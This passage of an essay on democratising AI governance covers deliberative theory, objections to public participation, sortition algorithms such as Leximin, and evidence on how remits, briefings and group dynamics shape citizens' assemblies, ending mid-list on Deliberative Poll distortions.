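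- Rhetoric covers tone, humour, images and the other ways in which speakers fit what they say to an audience. A noisy demonstration can get attention for a problem that a polite memo would not.
- Storytelling, which Young also called narrative, can convey an experience that listeners have never had, and can do so before there is an accepted vocabulary for it. Women had no recognised way to complain about sexual harassment until they had told one another enough stories to give it a name.

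Young meant these to supplement argument, and accepted that people can use any of them to mislead. The claimant's story shows that the software can wrongly stop a payment, but not how often it does, so a panel needs both her story and the error rates.

Storytelling also fails if listeners apply the wrong standard of proof. Wielinga and Buijsman take an example from the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus, in which an institution invites people of colour to describe the slights they experience and then asks them to prove that each one was not a misunderstanding. Hardly anyone could prove this, so there is little point in speaking.

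### The relational argument

Wielinga and Buijsman offer a relational argument for democratising AI, based on whether the people who make decisions treat those affected as equals. They do so because, if deliberation were valuable only for its results, a panel of experts that got better results would be a better choice. They do not dismiss results, but they think a fair process has value even if it does not improve them.

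Part of their case is empirical. Research on courts and other authorities has found that people care about having a chance to speak (voice) and about whether decision-makers are visibly willing to consider their needs (benevolence). People who think a process was fair are more satisfied with its result, even if they lose. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues found something similar in a 2019 experiment with an algorithm that divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining the algorithm's rules did not make it seem fairer, but letting people try other divisions, discuss them and overrule the algorithm did, even though 80% of groups left the division unchanged.

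Wielinga and Buijsman attribute this result to voice and benevolence, but they recognise that the participants may have discovered that no better division was available. The experiment should also worry advocates of deliberation a little, because if people think a process is fairer even when it changes nothing, a company can win their approval without giving anything up.

The other part of the case avoids this problem because it relies on Young's account of domination rather than on how people feel. Someone with no influence over a system that controls her income is dominated even if she enjoyed the consultation. Wielinga and Buijsman derive two requirements from this. Affected groups, especially those already oppressed, must be represented, and decision-makers must give their views real weight. Majority voting can fail the second requirement because the same minority can lose every time.

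This part of the argument is stronger, but Wielinga and Buijsman accept that a just procedure can sometimes outweigh the best outcome, and they don't say how much worse the outcome may be. If a patients' panel chose a hospital algorithm that missed a few more sick people than the experts' choice, many would accept that for the sake of giving patients control, but few would if it missed thousands more.

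### Himmelreich's case against democratising AI

The best-known critic of democratizing AI is Himmelreich, who also co-wrote *AI and Structural Injustice*. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), he makes five objections to the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from development to deployment. He does not oppose democratic control, and Maas and Moreno Inglés note that he favours a deliberative approach.

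**Weak grounds for requiring participation.** Public participation needs a justification because it is expensive and slow and may lead to worse-informed decisions. Maas and Moreno Inglés report an argument that coercive power, pervasive effects on people's lives or involvement in a system of cooperation could justify it, but that AI adds none of these. For example, courts already had coercive power before they used software to assess defendants.

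Maas and Moreno Inglés answer that AI does coerce people, because nobody in a modern society can opt out of it. This stretches the meaning of "coerce", since hardly anyone can opt out of electricity either, and most people accept that without wanting a say in every power station. Wielinga and Buijsman argue more convincingly that search engines and social networks could not exist without their algorithms, so no older institution can account for their effects. This defeats the objection for such products, and it would for transformative AI, whose effects would be pervasive by definition. Himmelreich's objection is still reasonable for the court's software, because the court may be the better target for reform.

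One objection is that public deliberation is redundant, because legislatures, regulators and courts already have authority over AI, and voters already choose the legislators. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that laws leave many important choices open. A legislature that requires AI systems to watermark their output, for example, has not decided whether companies may replace their translators with those systems. Lin adds that elected governments do not respond to everyone equally, citing research that American policy favours industry and the richest over the working and middle classes.

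These replies show that a right to vote is not enough, but they don't show that a new forum is the remedy. The legislature could pass a second law about translators. Lobbyists can also influence a new forum, as *The urban right to AI* (2026) acknowledges while defending participation. Some supporters of participation partly agree with Himmelreich. In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) think that democratic institutions and laws are better suited to some decisions, especially where the state uses force. At most, the replies establish that public deliberation is worth adding where legislators have been silent or have listened mainly to industry.

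Participation takes resources, and marginalised people often lack "the time, the money, the relevant social capital" to take part. If deliberation is open to everyone, the people with time to attend will make the decisions. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* also raises the concern about burdening citizens and recommends indirect democratic oversight instead.

*The urban right to AI* responds that cities already pay for consultation on roads and buildings, and that they should compare the cost of participation with the cost of a harmful system. That addresses the money but not the time. Choosing participants by lottery would save most of the time. If 100,000 residents each spent two hours on an open consultation, they would spend 200,000 hours in total. Ninety people meeting for 18.8 days, the OECD's average for a citizens' assembly, would spend about 13,500. Each of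 the 90 would still have to give up about 150 hours, so the organisers need to pay them and provide childcare. These measures answer most of the objection, but Wielinga and Buijsman point out that many people who claim unemployment benefit are too ill to work and so may be too ill to deliberate. Someone else will have to represent those who are.

**Moral myopia.** Himmelreich argues that popular participation creates oversights and moral problems of its own. A public worried about chatbots might overlook the less visible software that screens benefit claims, or a majority might approve surveillance of a minority it dislikes. Good briefings and extra seats in an assembly for the affected minority reduce these risks, but no design can rule them out. The remaining risk is a good reason to keep constitutional rights and courts that can overrule an assembly, just as they can overrule a parliament.

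The most important objection for an argument from justice is that democracy is the wrong kind of response to injustice. People who call for democratising AI usually begin with cases such as discriminatory hiring software, and a vote can easily leave the discrimination in place. Lin replies that Himmelreich mainly has in mind democracy as competitive elections or as a fair way of adding up preferences, neither of which rules out an unjust result. Deliberation is different because participants have to give reasons to one another, including to those a proposal would harm.

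Lin is right that the objection does not carry over directly to deliberation. She also cites studies suggesting that minipublics can overcome individual biases and produce more comprehensive solutions to social injustices. But a solution proposed in a report does not help the rejected job applicant until an employer or legislator adopts it. Wielinga and Buijsman say only that a representative and effective process is "likely to contribute", which is a reasonable guess. So Himmelreich loses the argument in principle, but whether deliberation reduces injustice in practice remains an open question.

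Himmelreich proposes making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. A welfare agency might have to publish what its software is for, hear from claimants and answer to an elected committee. The agency could also convene a minipublic, but his proposal suggests starting with the institution that makes the decision.

### Deliberation among unequals

Some of the strongest critics of deliberation share its democratic aims. The political scientist Lynn Sanders argued in *Against Deliberation* (1997) that an equal right to speak does not produce an equal hearing. On American juries, men and people of higher status tended to talk more and to become forepersons. Sanders also thought that demands for calm, reasonable talk about the common good could discredit people with angry or unusual complaints. She proposed giving testimony a larger role, so that people could describe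 their situation without first finding common ground.

Better design can do much to reduce this problem. Facilitators can invite quiet members to speak, and testimony and Young's forms of communication can let people contribute without formal argument. Disadvantaged people can also meet on their own before joining the others, a practice known as enclave deliberation.

Young herself described a problem that is harder to solve through better design. Her article *Activist Challenges to Deliberative Democracy* (2001) presents an imagined debate between a deliberative democrat and an activist who refuses to deliberate with the powerful. The activist argues, among other things, that even a discussion open to everyone will take for granted the institutions that cause the injustice. The participants, rich and poor, may also have absorbed the assumptions that keep those institutions in place.

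Letting members widen the remit is a partial defence, but a convenor that profits from the present arrangement is unlikely to invite them to question it, so protests and unions are needed too. A protest can put a question on the agenda that no convenor wanted to ask. A union of claims handlers can strike while the insurer still needs them, and the insurer cannot ignore a strike as it can a recommendation. Young thought democracy needed both activism and deliberation, and that people would often have to move between them.

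### Whether a few can decide for everyone

Seger and colleagues argue that a group chosen by lot has a stronger claim to democratic legitimacy than a group of volunteer stakeholders. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont denies that this claim is strong enough to make the group's decisions binding on everyone else.

Members of a minipublic start out resembling the population, but they then learn and change their minds, as intended. Their final views may be better than the public's but no longer represent them. Suppose 80% of an assembly votes to ban AI companions for children. A parent who was not there cannot know whether she would have voted with the majority after the same discussions. She did not choose the members and cannot vote them out. Lafont thinks that making their decision binding would require her to defer to it blindly.

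A larger or more accurate sample would not help a citizen who was not selected, because she would still be outside it. The remedy is to leave the binding decision to an elected legislature or a referendum. Lafont sees good uses for minipublics, such as challenging the majority's opinion or alerting the public to a neglected issue, so her objection does not apply to advisory assemblies. It is a serious problem for a company that asks a few hundred people about its model and then announces that the public has decided.

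### Unpaid and symbolic participation

Mona Sloane and colleagues warned in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) that the AI industry was at risk of "participation washing". The term criticises two practices: extracting work from people, often without pay or recognition, and describing it as participation; and inviting people to take part without giving them any power. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues treat the second as the defining feature of participation washing in *Position: The Right to AI* (2025). Lin has coined "democracy washing" for a similar misuse of the phrase "democratising AI".

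Better design can largely fix the first problem. Organisers can pay participants, credit them and let them raise the issues that matter to them. Wielinga and Buijsman also suggest inviting people mainly into governance, because helping to design a product takes more of their expertise and may mostly benefit its owner.

The second is about power. Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation" has eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom through informing and consultation to citizen control at the top. According to Mushkani and colleagues, AI developers usually only inform or consult their users. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) finds a similar pattern in the public sector, where agencies have become very good at documenting what communities tell them but don't let it limit what they do. More skilful facilitation would improve the documentation without giving communities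 more power over the agencies' decisions.

Maas and Moreno Inglés conclude that the law must give participation "teeth". They note that the EU's AI Act leaves much of the choice to companies, with phrases such as "when relevant" and "where appropriate". They would require an independent person trained in inclusion to take part in the design process. Developers would have to disclose what participants told them and how they used it, and participants could challenge the result. People could also refuse a system altogether. Because legal duties do not change who owns AI, Maas and Moreno Inglés also want to explore cooperatives and other forms of shared ownership.

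Lafont's objection limits how much legal force an assembly should have. A law can require a company to respond to an assembly without letting the assembly's members make decisions for everyone else. Litigation then becomes useful, because a court can enforce a legal duty to consult or give reasons but usually can't enforce a company's voluntary promise to listen.

San Francisco's Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance, which Lin discusses, combines a duty of this kind with ordinary legislation. It calls for "meaningful public input" before the city decides on surveillance technology, and for officials to give that input "significant weight". It also bans the police from using facial recognition. Officials could still give the public's views less weight than they deserve, but the ban would apply regardless.

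## How participants are chosen

Open meetings attract people with free time and strong views, and a convenor who picks an assembly's members can strongly influence its conclusions. Most organisers of minipublics therefore choose members by lottery, a method called sortition. Gąsiorowska (2023), in *Sortition and its Principles*, identifies randomness, representation and equality as the principles behind it. These are hard to satisfy together because some kinds of people are much more willing to take part than others.

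### Two lotteries

The most common method is the two-stage lottery that DemocracyNext recommends, in which organizers send invitations at random and then draw participants by lot from those who volunteer. Chwalisz found it in 59% of the processes that the OECD had studied by 2020. The second draw normally uses quotas for at least gender, age, location and some measure of income or education.

Organisers cannot select people who are missing from their list. Spada and Peixoto (2025) point out in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* that electoral registers may omit immigrants, homeless people and residents of informal settlements. In Germany, municipalities hold the registers, so organisers have to sample towns before people. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) develops algorithms for choosing the towns.

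Most people who receive an invitation turn it down. In the 343 processes with usable figures in the OECD's data, Spada and Peixoto found a median acceptance rate of 4%, and nine in ten processes were below 11%. These figures are only roughly comparable because the rate depends on what counts as acceptance. For a British assembly on Brexit in 2017, recruiters contacted 5,000 people, of whom 2,742 (55%) expressed interest and 1,155 (23%) agreed to join the pool. Jacquet (2017), in *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics*, reports rates from 1% to 30%.

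### Who declines

Participants tend to be older, better educated and more interested in politics than the general population, and they are more likely to be men. Jacquet notes that these differences are smaller than in conventional politics. The pool for Switzerland's 2025 Citizens' Assembly was typical, with men, people with more education and frequent voters overrepresented among the 2,004 people who registered, according to the University of Zurich's *Composition*. The second lottery corrected the gender imbalance and most of the imbalance in education and voting.

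Jacquet interviewed 34 people about why they had declined invitations to three Belgian minipublics, each with an acceptance rate of about 3%. Many wanted to keep their weekends for family or work, had another engagement, or expected the event to have no influence. Others felt incompetent, disliked speaking in groups, or saw the invitation as manipulation by politicians. One retired man remembered people mocking him at a local meeting and did not want that to happen again. A construction worker would have given his opinion on a new roundabout but not on social security. AI may put off even more people like him because it sounds like a subject for specialists.

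The interviews show that some reasons for refusing are also political opinions, but not how common each reason is in the population. Organisers can persuade a few of these people, but probably not many. In *Overcoming hurdles to participation*, the consultancy ifok examined more than 800 refusals and judged about 3 to 7% of them avoidable.

### What quotas correct

Suppose a city invites 10,000 adults, half of them without a university degree, to an assembly on AI in public services. Four hundred people volunteer, but only 60 of them lack a degree. A simple lottery for 40 seats would give people without degrees about six seats, so the organisers reserve 20 for them. Each of the 60 now has a 1 in 3 chance of a seat, and each of the other 340 has a 1 in 17 chance of one of the remaining 20.

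The organisers invited 5,000 people with degrees and 5,000 without, and each group gets 20 seats, so an invited person's average chance of getting a seat was 0.4% in both groups. The quota compensates for graduates' greater willingness to volunteer, which is why it looks unfair to them when only volunteers are compared.

Matching the panel to the population by education cannot make the 60 volunteers without degrees resemble the 4,940 people without degrees who did not volunteer. If the people who distrust the city council did not volunteer, the panel will have the right number of members without degrees but too few who distrust the council. Spada and Peixoto stress that a larger panel would have the same bias. Pollsters can partly correct a skewed sample by giving some answers more weight, but an assembly cannot do this because each member has one vote.

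Organisers can add quotas for attitudes. The Swiss assembly took account of political orientation and how often people voted, and an assembly on AI could ask volunteers whether they expect the technology to help or harm them. This works only if a good survey shows how common each attitude is in the population. Each further quota makes it harder to find a panel that meets them all.

Quotas for individual traits don't guarantee that a panel will represent combinations of those traits. A panel can have enough women and enough people without degrees while having hardly any women without degrees. Spada and Peixoto calculate that four traits with five categories each, plus two genders, produce 1,250 combinations. A panel of 40 can include at most 40 of them.

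### A fairer lottery within the quotas

Organisers who set several quotas at once need software to find a panel that meets them all. Older programs filled the seats one by one, choosing at random among volunteers who seemed unlikely to break a quota later. These programs usually found a valid panel, but they did not control each volunteer's chance of being chosen.

Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, changed the order of the steps. Their algorithm first finds whole panels that meet every quota, then assigns each panel a probability and draws one. A volunteer's chance of being selected is the sum of the probabilities of all the panels that include them. Organisers use a version called Leximin, which sets the probabilities so that the lowest individual chance is as high as possible, then raises the second-lowest as far as possible,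 and so on.

A tiny example shows how this works. Six people volunteer for a panel of two, which must have one woman and one man, and one person with a degree and one without. Ana and Bea are women with degrees, Carl and Dev are men without degrees, Eve is a woman without a degree and Finn is a man with one. Only five panels meet the quotas:

| Panel | Probability if all panels are equally likely | Probability in one Leximin solution |
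|---|---|---|
| Ana and Carl | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| Ana and Dev | 1/5 | 0 |
| Bea and Carl | 1/5 | 0 |
| Bea and Dev | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| Eve and Finn | 1/5 | 1/3 |

If all five panels are equally likely, Ana has a 40% chance of being chosen because she appears in two of them, while Eve has a 20% chance because she appears in only one. Leximin gives everyone a 1 in 3 chance. Perfect equality is rarely possible in real pools. Real pools also have far too many possible panels to list, so the algorithm starts with a few, finds the fairest probabilities for them, and keeps adding the panel that would improve fairness most until no addition helps.

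Flanigan and colleagues compared Leximin with the program that the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits panels, had used before. They ran both on ten real pools of volunteers from Europe and North America. In nine of the ten pools, the older program gave some volunteers almost no chance of being chosen. The largest pool had 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, so an equal chance would have been 6.4%. The volunteer least likely to be chosen had a chance of at most 0.03% under the older program and 2.6% under Leximin. The volunteers the older program almost never chose tended to belong to several groups that had volunteered in large numbers.

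The new method also makes the draw easier to check. For an assembly in Michigan, the researchers helped convert Leximin's output into a list of 1,000 panels, and lottery machines picked one in public. Volunteers could count how many of the panels included them.

Giving individuals equal chances of selection does not determine who serves with whom. In the Leximin solution above, Ana never serves with Dev, although their panel would meet the quotas. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) found the same problem in data from 86 real lotteries. Leximin draws on relatively few panels, with less varied combinations of traits. When the researchers removed one quota at a time, such as age, Leximin often had no chance of selecting a panel that still met it. This suggests that its panels may also be unrepresentative on the many traits that organisers never measure.

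An alternative method makes every valid panel equally likely. The panels are more varied, but the volunteer least likely to be chosen had an average chance of 3.4%, compared with 8.0% under Leximin. A combined version aims to match Leximin's individual chances while spreading the draw over as many panels as possible. It kept nearly all of the variety, but it finished within the time limit on only 48 of the 86 pools. It seems the best choice for pools where it can finish in time.

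### Replacing people who drop out

A balanced panel can become unbalanced before it meets, because people can drop out in the months that often pass between the lottery and the first session. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, compared dropout rates in 25 American and Canadian assemblies. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and those with the least education dropped out more often. The researchers suspect that people with less money find it harder to cope when childcare falls through or an employer changes a shift.

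Organisers usually keep alternates and have to choose them before they know who will drop out. Some select a second panel with the same quotas. Suppose that, in the example above, 20% of the members without degrees drop out but only 5% of the graduates do. The panel will lose about four people without degrees and one graduate, so a reserve list divided equally between the two groups would contain too many graduates.

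The algorithm that Assos and colleagues propose uses data from past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out. It then simulates many possible sets of dropouts and chooses the alternates who would, on average, best restore the quotas. The researchers tested it on three American assemblies. When they assumed their estimates were correct, a reserve list half the size of the panel did as well as free choice from the whole pool. When they used the actual dropouts instead, the algorithm did best in one assembly, and a simpler version that assumed equal dropout rates did best in the other two. Both usually beat the methods that resemble current practice. Better records would probably improve the estimates. For example, the researchers had no data on how far members lived from the venue.

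The algorithm picks alternates without a lottery. This may favour volunteers from groups that rarely drop out, or may give people a reason to lie about their traits. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) presents a method meant to protect panels against dropouts while keeping volunteers' chances of selection relatively equal.

### Small groups

Even if everyone accepted the invitation and nobody dropped out, a fair lottery could leave out a small group. Suppose 2% of a city's residents are deaf and the city draws 40 people at random. Each seat has a 98% chance of going to a hearing person, so the chance that the panel has no deaf members is 0.98^40, or about 45%. The chance that it has exactly one is about 36%. The city would need a panel of 149 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one deaf member.

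A quota in proportion to the population hardly helps, because a group that makes up 2% of the population would get less than one of 40 seats. One deaf member cannot represent the range of opinion among deaf people, and the other members may ignore her. This is a serious failure if the assembly is about replacing sign-language interpreters with AI, because the people with the most at stake have almost no part in the discussion.

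Organisers have several remedies, with different effects on equality of chances:

| Remedy | Benefit for a small group | Effect on equal chances |
|---|---|---|
| Extra invitations | More volunteers | Unequal chances of an invitation |
| Reserved or extra seats | Several members on the panel | Unequal chances of a seat |
| Separate panel | Its own discussion and recommendations | Only the group is eligible |
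| Community assemblies | Anyone interested can take part | Usually no lottery |
| Pay, childcare and interpretation | Fewer practical obstacles | None |

Sending extra invitations to some groups is the mildest departure from giving everyone an equal chance of selection. Climate Assembly UK sent 20% of its 30,000 letters to the lowest-income postcodes, according to The Living Library's *Citizen assemblies and the challenges of democratic equality*. Extra letters make a quota easier to fill but do not raise it.

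Reserving seats for a disadvantaged group gives its members a better chance of being chosen than other people have. In a city of 100,000 adults, reserving four of the 40 seats for a group of 2,000 gives each member a 0.2% chance, compared with 0.037% for everyone else. A panel made up only of the disadvantaged group goes further and can also remedy unequal participation in discussion, but the convenor may then treat its report as the view of a special interest group.

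Community assemblies can reach many more people. The Global Assembly, a deliberation on climate change, published a toolkit for people who wanted to organise local versions of its official process. *Assembly Guides and Resources*, from Partners for Dignity & Rights, recommends the toolkit to social movements. However, people choose for themselves whether to join a community assembly, so the results are weak evidence of what the wider population thinks.

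Practical support is the easiest remedy to defend, because it helps people take part who otherwise could not. Besides pay and help with care costs, DemocracyNext recommends interpreters or a paid "language buddy". But support alone will not solve the problem. The three Belgian minipublics Jacquet studied paid for travel and arranged childcare, though they did not pay participants for their time, and their acceptance rates were still about 3%. Spada and Peixoto add that higher payments might introduce biases, and that even compulsory jury service in the United States produces juries that are disproportionately white, older and more educated.

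The main objection to targeted recruitment is that it gives up the equal chance of selection that makes sortition attractive. DemocracyNext opposes invitations that bypass the lottery for this reason. It also worries that members recruited separately will feel they are there only to represent a group. These arguments are good ones against letting a charity or company nominate members, but they are weaker against extra seats that organisers fill by lottery within a group, because those members are also chosen by chance and can speak for themselves.

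Quotas already give volunteers unequal chances of selection so that the panel resembles the population. Extra seats go further by giving a group more than its share of the population. If deaf people hold four seats of 40, a close vote no longer indicates what a typical group of residents would decide. The convenor could also give extra seats to the groups most likely to produce the result it wants. Spada and Peixoto would still rather correct specific failures of inclusion than claim to represent everyone, which they think small minipublics cannot do. This seems right when a decision mainly affects an identifiable group, provided that the organisers explain in advance why they chose that group and report how the extra seats affected close votes. For a general question, such as how much a city should spend on AI, the case for ordinary quotas is stronger.

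### Who counts as affected

All of these methods require the organisers to know which population the panel should resemble. A city can use its residents, but a company that sells an AI model in a hundred countries has no obvious equivalent. Its customers are only some of the people the model affects.

*From Clicks to Consensus* proposes "consent assemblies", whose members are chosen by lot from the people affected by a use of personal data. The members decide on behalf of everyone affected whether to allow that use and on what conditions. One proposed application is the training of generative AI, where asking everyone individually is impractical because companies reuse old data and one person's messages often contain information about others. The pool of potential members is not limited to a company's customers, but nobody has a complete list of the people whose data a model was trained on.

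The difficulty takes a different form for each group that a national lottery would miss:

- Data workers are fairly easy to find through their employers. But an employer that controls the invitations could discourage critics, so unions or independent researchers would be safer recruiters.
- People in other countries may depend on a model as much as people in the country where its developer is based. A government can invite them to give evidence or pay for panels abroad, but its own voters may not accept foreigners as members. Global lotteries would avoid this problem, at the price of having no government to carry out the result.
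- Future people cannot volunteer or be on any list. An assembly can ask some members to argue on their behalf or give young adults extra seats, but today's 18-year-olds are not the people of 2150. These members can only guess what future people would want, and nobody can later tell them that they guessed wrong.

Even a perfect list would not settle how to divide the seats. Suppose a model has a billion users and 10,000 people label its data. A proportional panel of 1,000 would include, on average, 0.01 data workers, although the model may determine their whole income and save a typical user only a few minutes a day. If seats depend on how much is at stake, the data workers should have many more, but then someone has to judge the stakes before the deliberation begins.

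That judgment also depends on the decision. Releasing a model that can process insurance claims affects claims handlers such as Denise, while holding it back affects customers who would have paid less for insurance. A group cannot decide democratically who belongs to it until someone has decided who may vote on the question, which political theorists call the boundary problem. In practice the convenor draws the first boundary. It can reduce the risk of a self-serving choice by publishing its reasons, letting outsiders challenge them before the invitations go out, and allowing the members to call in people it left out.

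## How the question, the briefing and the discussion shape the result

Even when a panel is well chosen, other people set its question and select its information, and some members talk more than others in the discussion. All of these can influence the recommendations, whether or not anyone intends it.

### What the remit allows

A welfare office that is considering software to check benefit claims could ask a citizens' jury, "How should this office use AI?" The jury might recommend that an official review every refusal, but it could not easily recommend against the software, because it was asked only how to use AI. The jury could reject the software if it were asked, "Should this system be built?" If the office asked how to shorten the wait for a decision, the jury could recommend a measure that doesn't involve AI, such as hiring ten more staff.

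*AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), an official workbook for British civil servants, starts its impact assessment with the broader question of whether an AI tool is the right solution, given the existing technology, the available data and staff, and the nature of the problem. However, the team planning the project answers this question, and the people the system would affect may have no part in it.

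The wording can also push members towards action. Pfeffer (2026), in *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?*, compared 490 recommendations from six climate assemblies in western Europe with their governments' policies. Of these, 328 were more ambitious than existing policy and only one was less ambitious. One likely reason is that members don't have to win elections. But Pfeffer also notes that people asked for "solutions" are unlikely to recommend doing less, and may leave out measures that divide them, as the French assembly did with a carbon tax. The comparison cannot separate these explanations. An assembly asked how hospitals can benefit from AI would probably also tend to recommend doing something. A convenor that wants to know whether to go ahead can list "no system" among the options and brief members on it as thoroughly as on the others.

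### Narrow and open questions

An open question is not always better than a narrow one. In *Setting the agenda for climate assemblies*, Pfeffer (2024) interviewed 14 people who had organised, commissioned, studied or advised climate assemblies, and found that which kind of question they preferred depended on what they thought was holding policy back. Those who believed the government wanted to act but needed help tended to favour narrow questions that fitted its current plans. Those who saw the government as part of the problem tended to favour open questions, which let members challenge established practices.

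Narrow questions give members time to work out proposals that officials can use, but may exclude what matters most to the members. Open questions leave room for unconventional ideas, but the results are often vaguer, and a long list of proposals makes it easier for a government to pick only the ones it already liked. A large part of the problem is that long lists leave little time for each proposal. Several national climate assemblies produced about 100 proposals, which would allow 24 minutes for each if an assembly had 40 hours for drafting. The organisers of a later German assembly on nutrition set a limit of nine, to make members decide on their priorities. With the same 40 hours, members could spend almost four and a half hours on each.

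The interviews record what practitioners believe, not what happened when convenors tried different questions. Only two of the 14 practitioners mainly took the view that assemblies should disrupt existing policy. A briefing from CAST, a British centre for research on climate and society, puts that view more strongly. *Who holds the power* (2024) argues that a narrow scope gives convenors power that often goes unseen, and that citizens should have more control over the agenda.

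The convenor's interests are probably the best guide to how open a question should be. A county that has already decided to limit its use of AI can reasonably ask a narrow question about where the limits should be. A company that profits from the present arrangement should ask an open question, but it has little reason to. Pfeffer sees the same difficulty with governments, which are unlikely to set agendas that challenge them. One remedy would be to let citizens start an assembly by collecting enough signatures.

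Convenors can also share control of the question. The Finnish government kept control, and asked a climate jury to assess 14 proposals that the government had written. In Scotland, a group that included members of parliament, civil servants, scientists and representatives of interest groups set the remit. Members of the Danish climate assembly helped shape their own remit, and in the German-speaking part of Belgium citizens choose the topics. Experience in Denmark suggests that members need expert help to choose well, which gives some influence back to whoever selects the experts.

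Pfeffer's interviewees seemed to disagree about whether some subjects are too technical for ordinary people, but most of the disagreement disappeared when Pfeffer asked further questions. Experts are better placed to say which mix of power sources gives the cheapest electricity, but citizens can say how much they care about price, emissions and fairness. Similarly, an engineer can measure which of two programs makes fewer mistakes with benefit claims, but a jury should decide how many honest claimants may lose a payment for each fraud the office catches.

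### Choosing the experts and the materials

The jury still needs to know how many mistakes the program makes, and the company that sells it may be the only one with the figures. This problem is worse for frontier AI. Company staff know how a model behaved during training and what the company plans to release next, while academics may have to wait for the public version. An assembly on the pace of AI development would lack important information if it heard only from outsiders, but the company staff who could provide it have incomes that depend on the answer.

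Organisers should hear from both and make all witnesses disclose their interests. They should ask company witnesses for evidence that outsiders can check, and tell the jury when a company refuses. Inviting one optimist and one pessimist is not enough, because both may be computer scientists who assume the office will buy something. A claimant whose payments were stopped by mistake could tell the jury things that neither of them knows.

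As a safeguard, organisers of Deliberative Polls usually ask an advisory board whose members disagree to review the briefing materials, so that each side can object to what the other wants to include. This protects participants only against biases that someone on the board opposes. If the vendor, the welfare office and the regulator all want the software, none of them will complain that the case against it is missing. Adding a claimants' group and a union to the board would help.

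Members can also call their own witnesses. This lets them fill gaps the organisers missed or preferred to leave, but people rarely ask to hear an argument they don't know exists. It works better if members get help from an independent person and time between sessions to look for witnesses.

The briefing matters much less to people who did not take part. In survey experiments in the United States and Germany, Pfeffer and colleagues told some respondents that a climate assembly had heard from scientists in several fields. This made the assembly somewhat more credible and persuasive, but the effects in these experiments were generally no larger than 0.16 of a standard deviation.

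### Whether information or discussion changes minds

How much influence the briefing's writer has depends partly on whether members change their minds because of the information or because of one another. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer tracked the opinions of a small citizens' jury on a road through a rainforest in Queensland. They reported that jurors' opinions changed more while they were taking in information than during the formal discussion that followed. A single jury is weak evidence, though, and the order of the stages may have mattered, because jurors who had already changed their minds had less reason to do so again.

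Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues addressed part of this problem in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), an experiment inside a Deliberative Poll in and around New Haven, Connecticut. Half of the participants deliberated first about expanding the local airport and then about sharing tax revenue between towns, while the other half did the reverse. This separated the effect of the sessions from that of everything else, such as reading the materials at home. The sessions had only a slight effect on opinions about the airport, already a well-known controversy, and a much larger one on opinions about revenue sharing, which few people had thought about. But sessions in a Deliberative Poll include questions to experts as well as discussion, and the experiment could not fully separate their effects.

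Marina Lindell cites other studies in which people who knew less changed their opinions more. If this also holds for AI, an assembly on an obscure subject such as safety testing will be easier to steer than one on a familiar subject such as job losses, so its organisers should take more care over the briefing.

Discussion may still change some opinions by passing good arguments from one member to another. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links changes of opinion after deliberation to people selectively adopting well-reasoned arguments, although the association depended on how the researchers defined a good argument. Critics of climate assemblies instead suspect causes such as unbalanced information and pressure to conform, and Pfeffer regards the question as unsettled. Inexpensive surveys of members before the briefing, after it and again after the discussion could teach organisers a good deal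 about the effect of each stage.

### Who speaks in small groups

The evidence on who takes part in the discussion is better. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, assigned 470 Americans to 94 groups of five, with anywhere from zero to five women in each. Each group had to decide how to redistribute the money its members would earn in a later task. Its options included letting everyone keep their own earnings, guaranteeing a minimum and sharing everything equally. Some groups, chosen at random, had to decide unanimously, and the rest by majority. Nobody moderated the discussions, which lasted 25 minutes on average, and software measured how long each person spoke.

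In a group of five, an equal share of the talking is 20%. The average shares in the mixed groups were:

| Women in the group | Unanimity: each man | Unanimity: each woman | Majority: each man | Majority: each woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5% | 17.9% | 21.8% | 13.0% |
| 2 | 21.6% | 17.6% | 22.2% | 16.6% |
| 3 | 24.0% | 17.3% | 25.5% | 16.3% |
| 4 | 28.9% | 17.8% | 18.3% | 20.4% |

Under majority rule, the only woman in a group spoke just 60% as much as the average man in it. Women spoke as much as men only when there were four of them. Under unanimity, the difference was small and not statistically significant when women were in the minority, probably because the men needed their votes. But unanimity also helped men in the minority. A lone man among four women took 28.9% of the speaking time, so women did worse under this rule when there were more of them.

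The researchers had expected three women to be enough for equality under majority rule, but that combination had the largest gap of the four. Only seven groups had it, so the result may be due to chance. The overall pattern remained after the researchers allowed for participants' views on redistribution, so women's agreement with what others had already proposed does not fully explain it.

After the discussion, each member named the most influential person in the group, and people who had talked more got more votes. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant found in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation* that when a group had few women and decided by majority rule, the women received more negative interruptions than positive ones. Both the women and the other members then saw these women as less influential. This is a measurable form of what Young called internal exclusion.

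All the participants were white and came from two places in the United States, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. The researchers also did not examine whose preferences won. A discussion of AI could be more unequal, because earlier research found that men have higher status in a discussion when people regard its subject as masculine, and many people probably see technology that way.

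### Deliberative Polls and village assemblies

Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, looked at opinions instead of speech. They used data from 21 Deliberative Polls, which gave them 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue, and tested for three distortions:

- Homogenisation means that the members' opinions become more alike.
- Polarisation means that the group's average opinion moves towards the nearer extreme.
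- Domination means that the average moves towards the original opinion of the socially advantaged members, such as men or people with more education.

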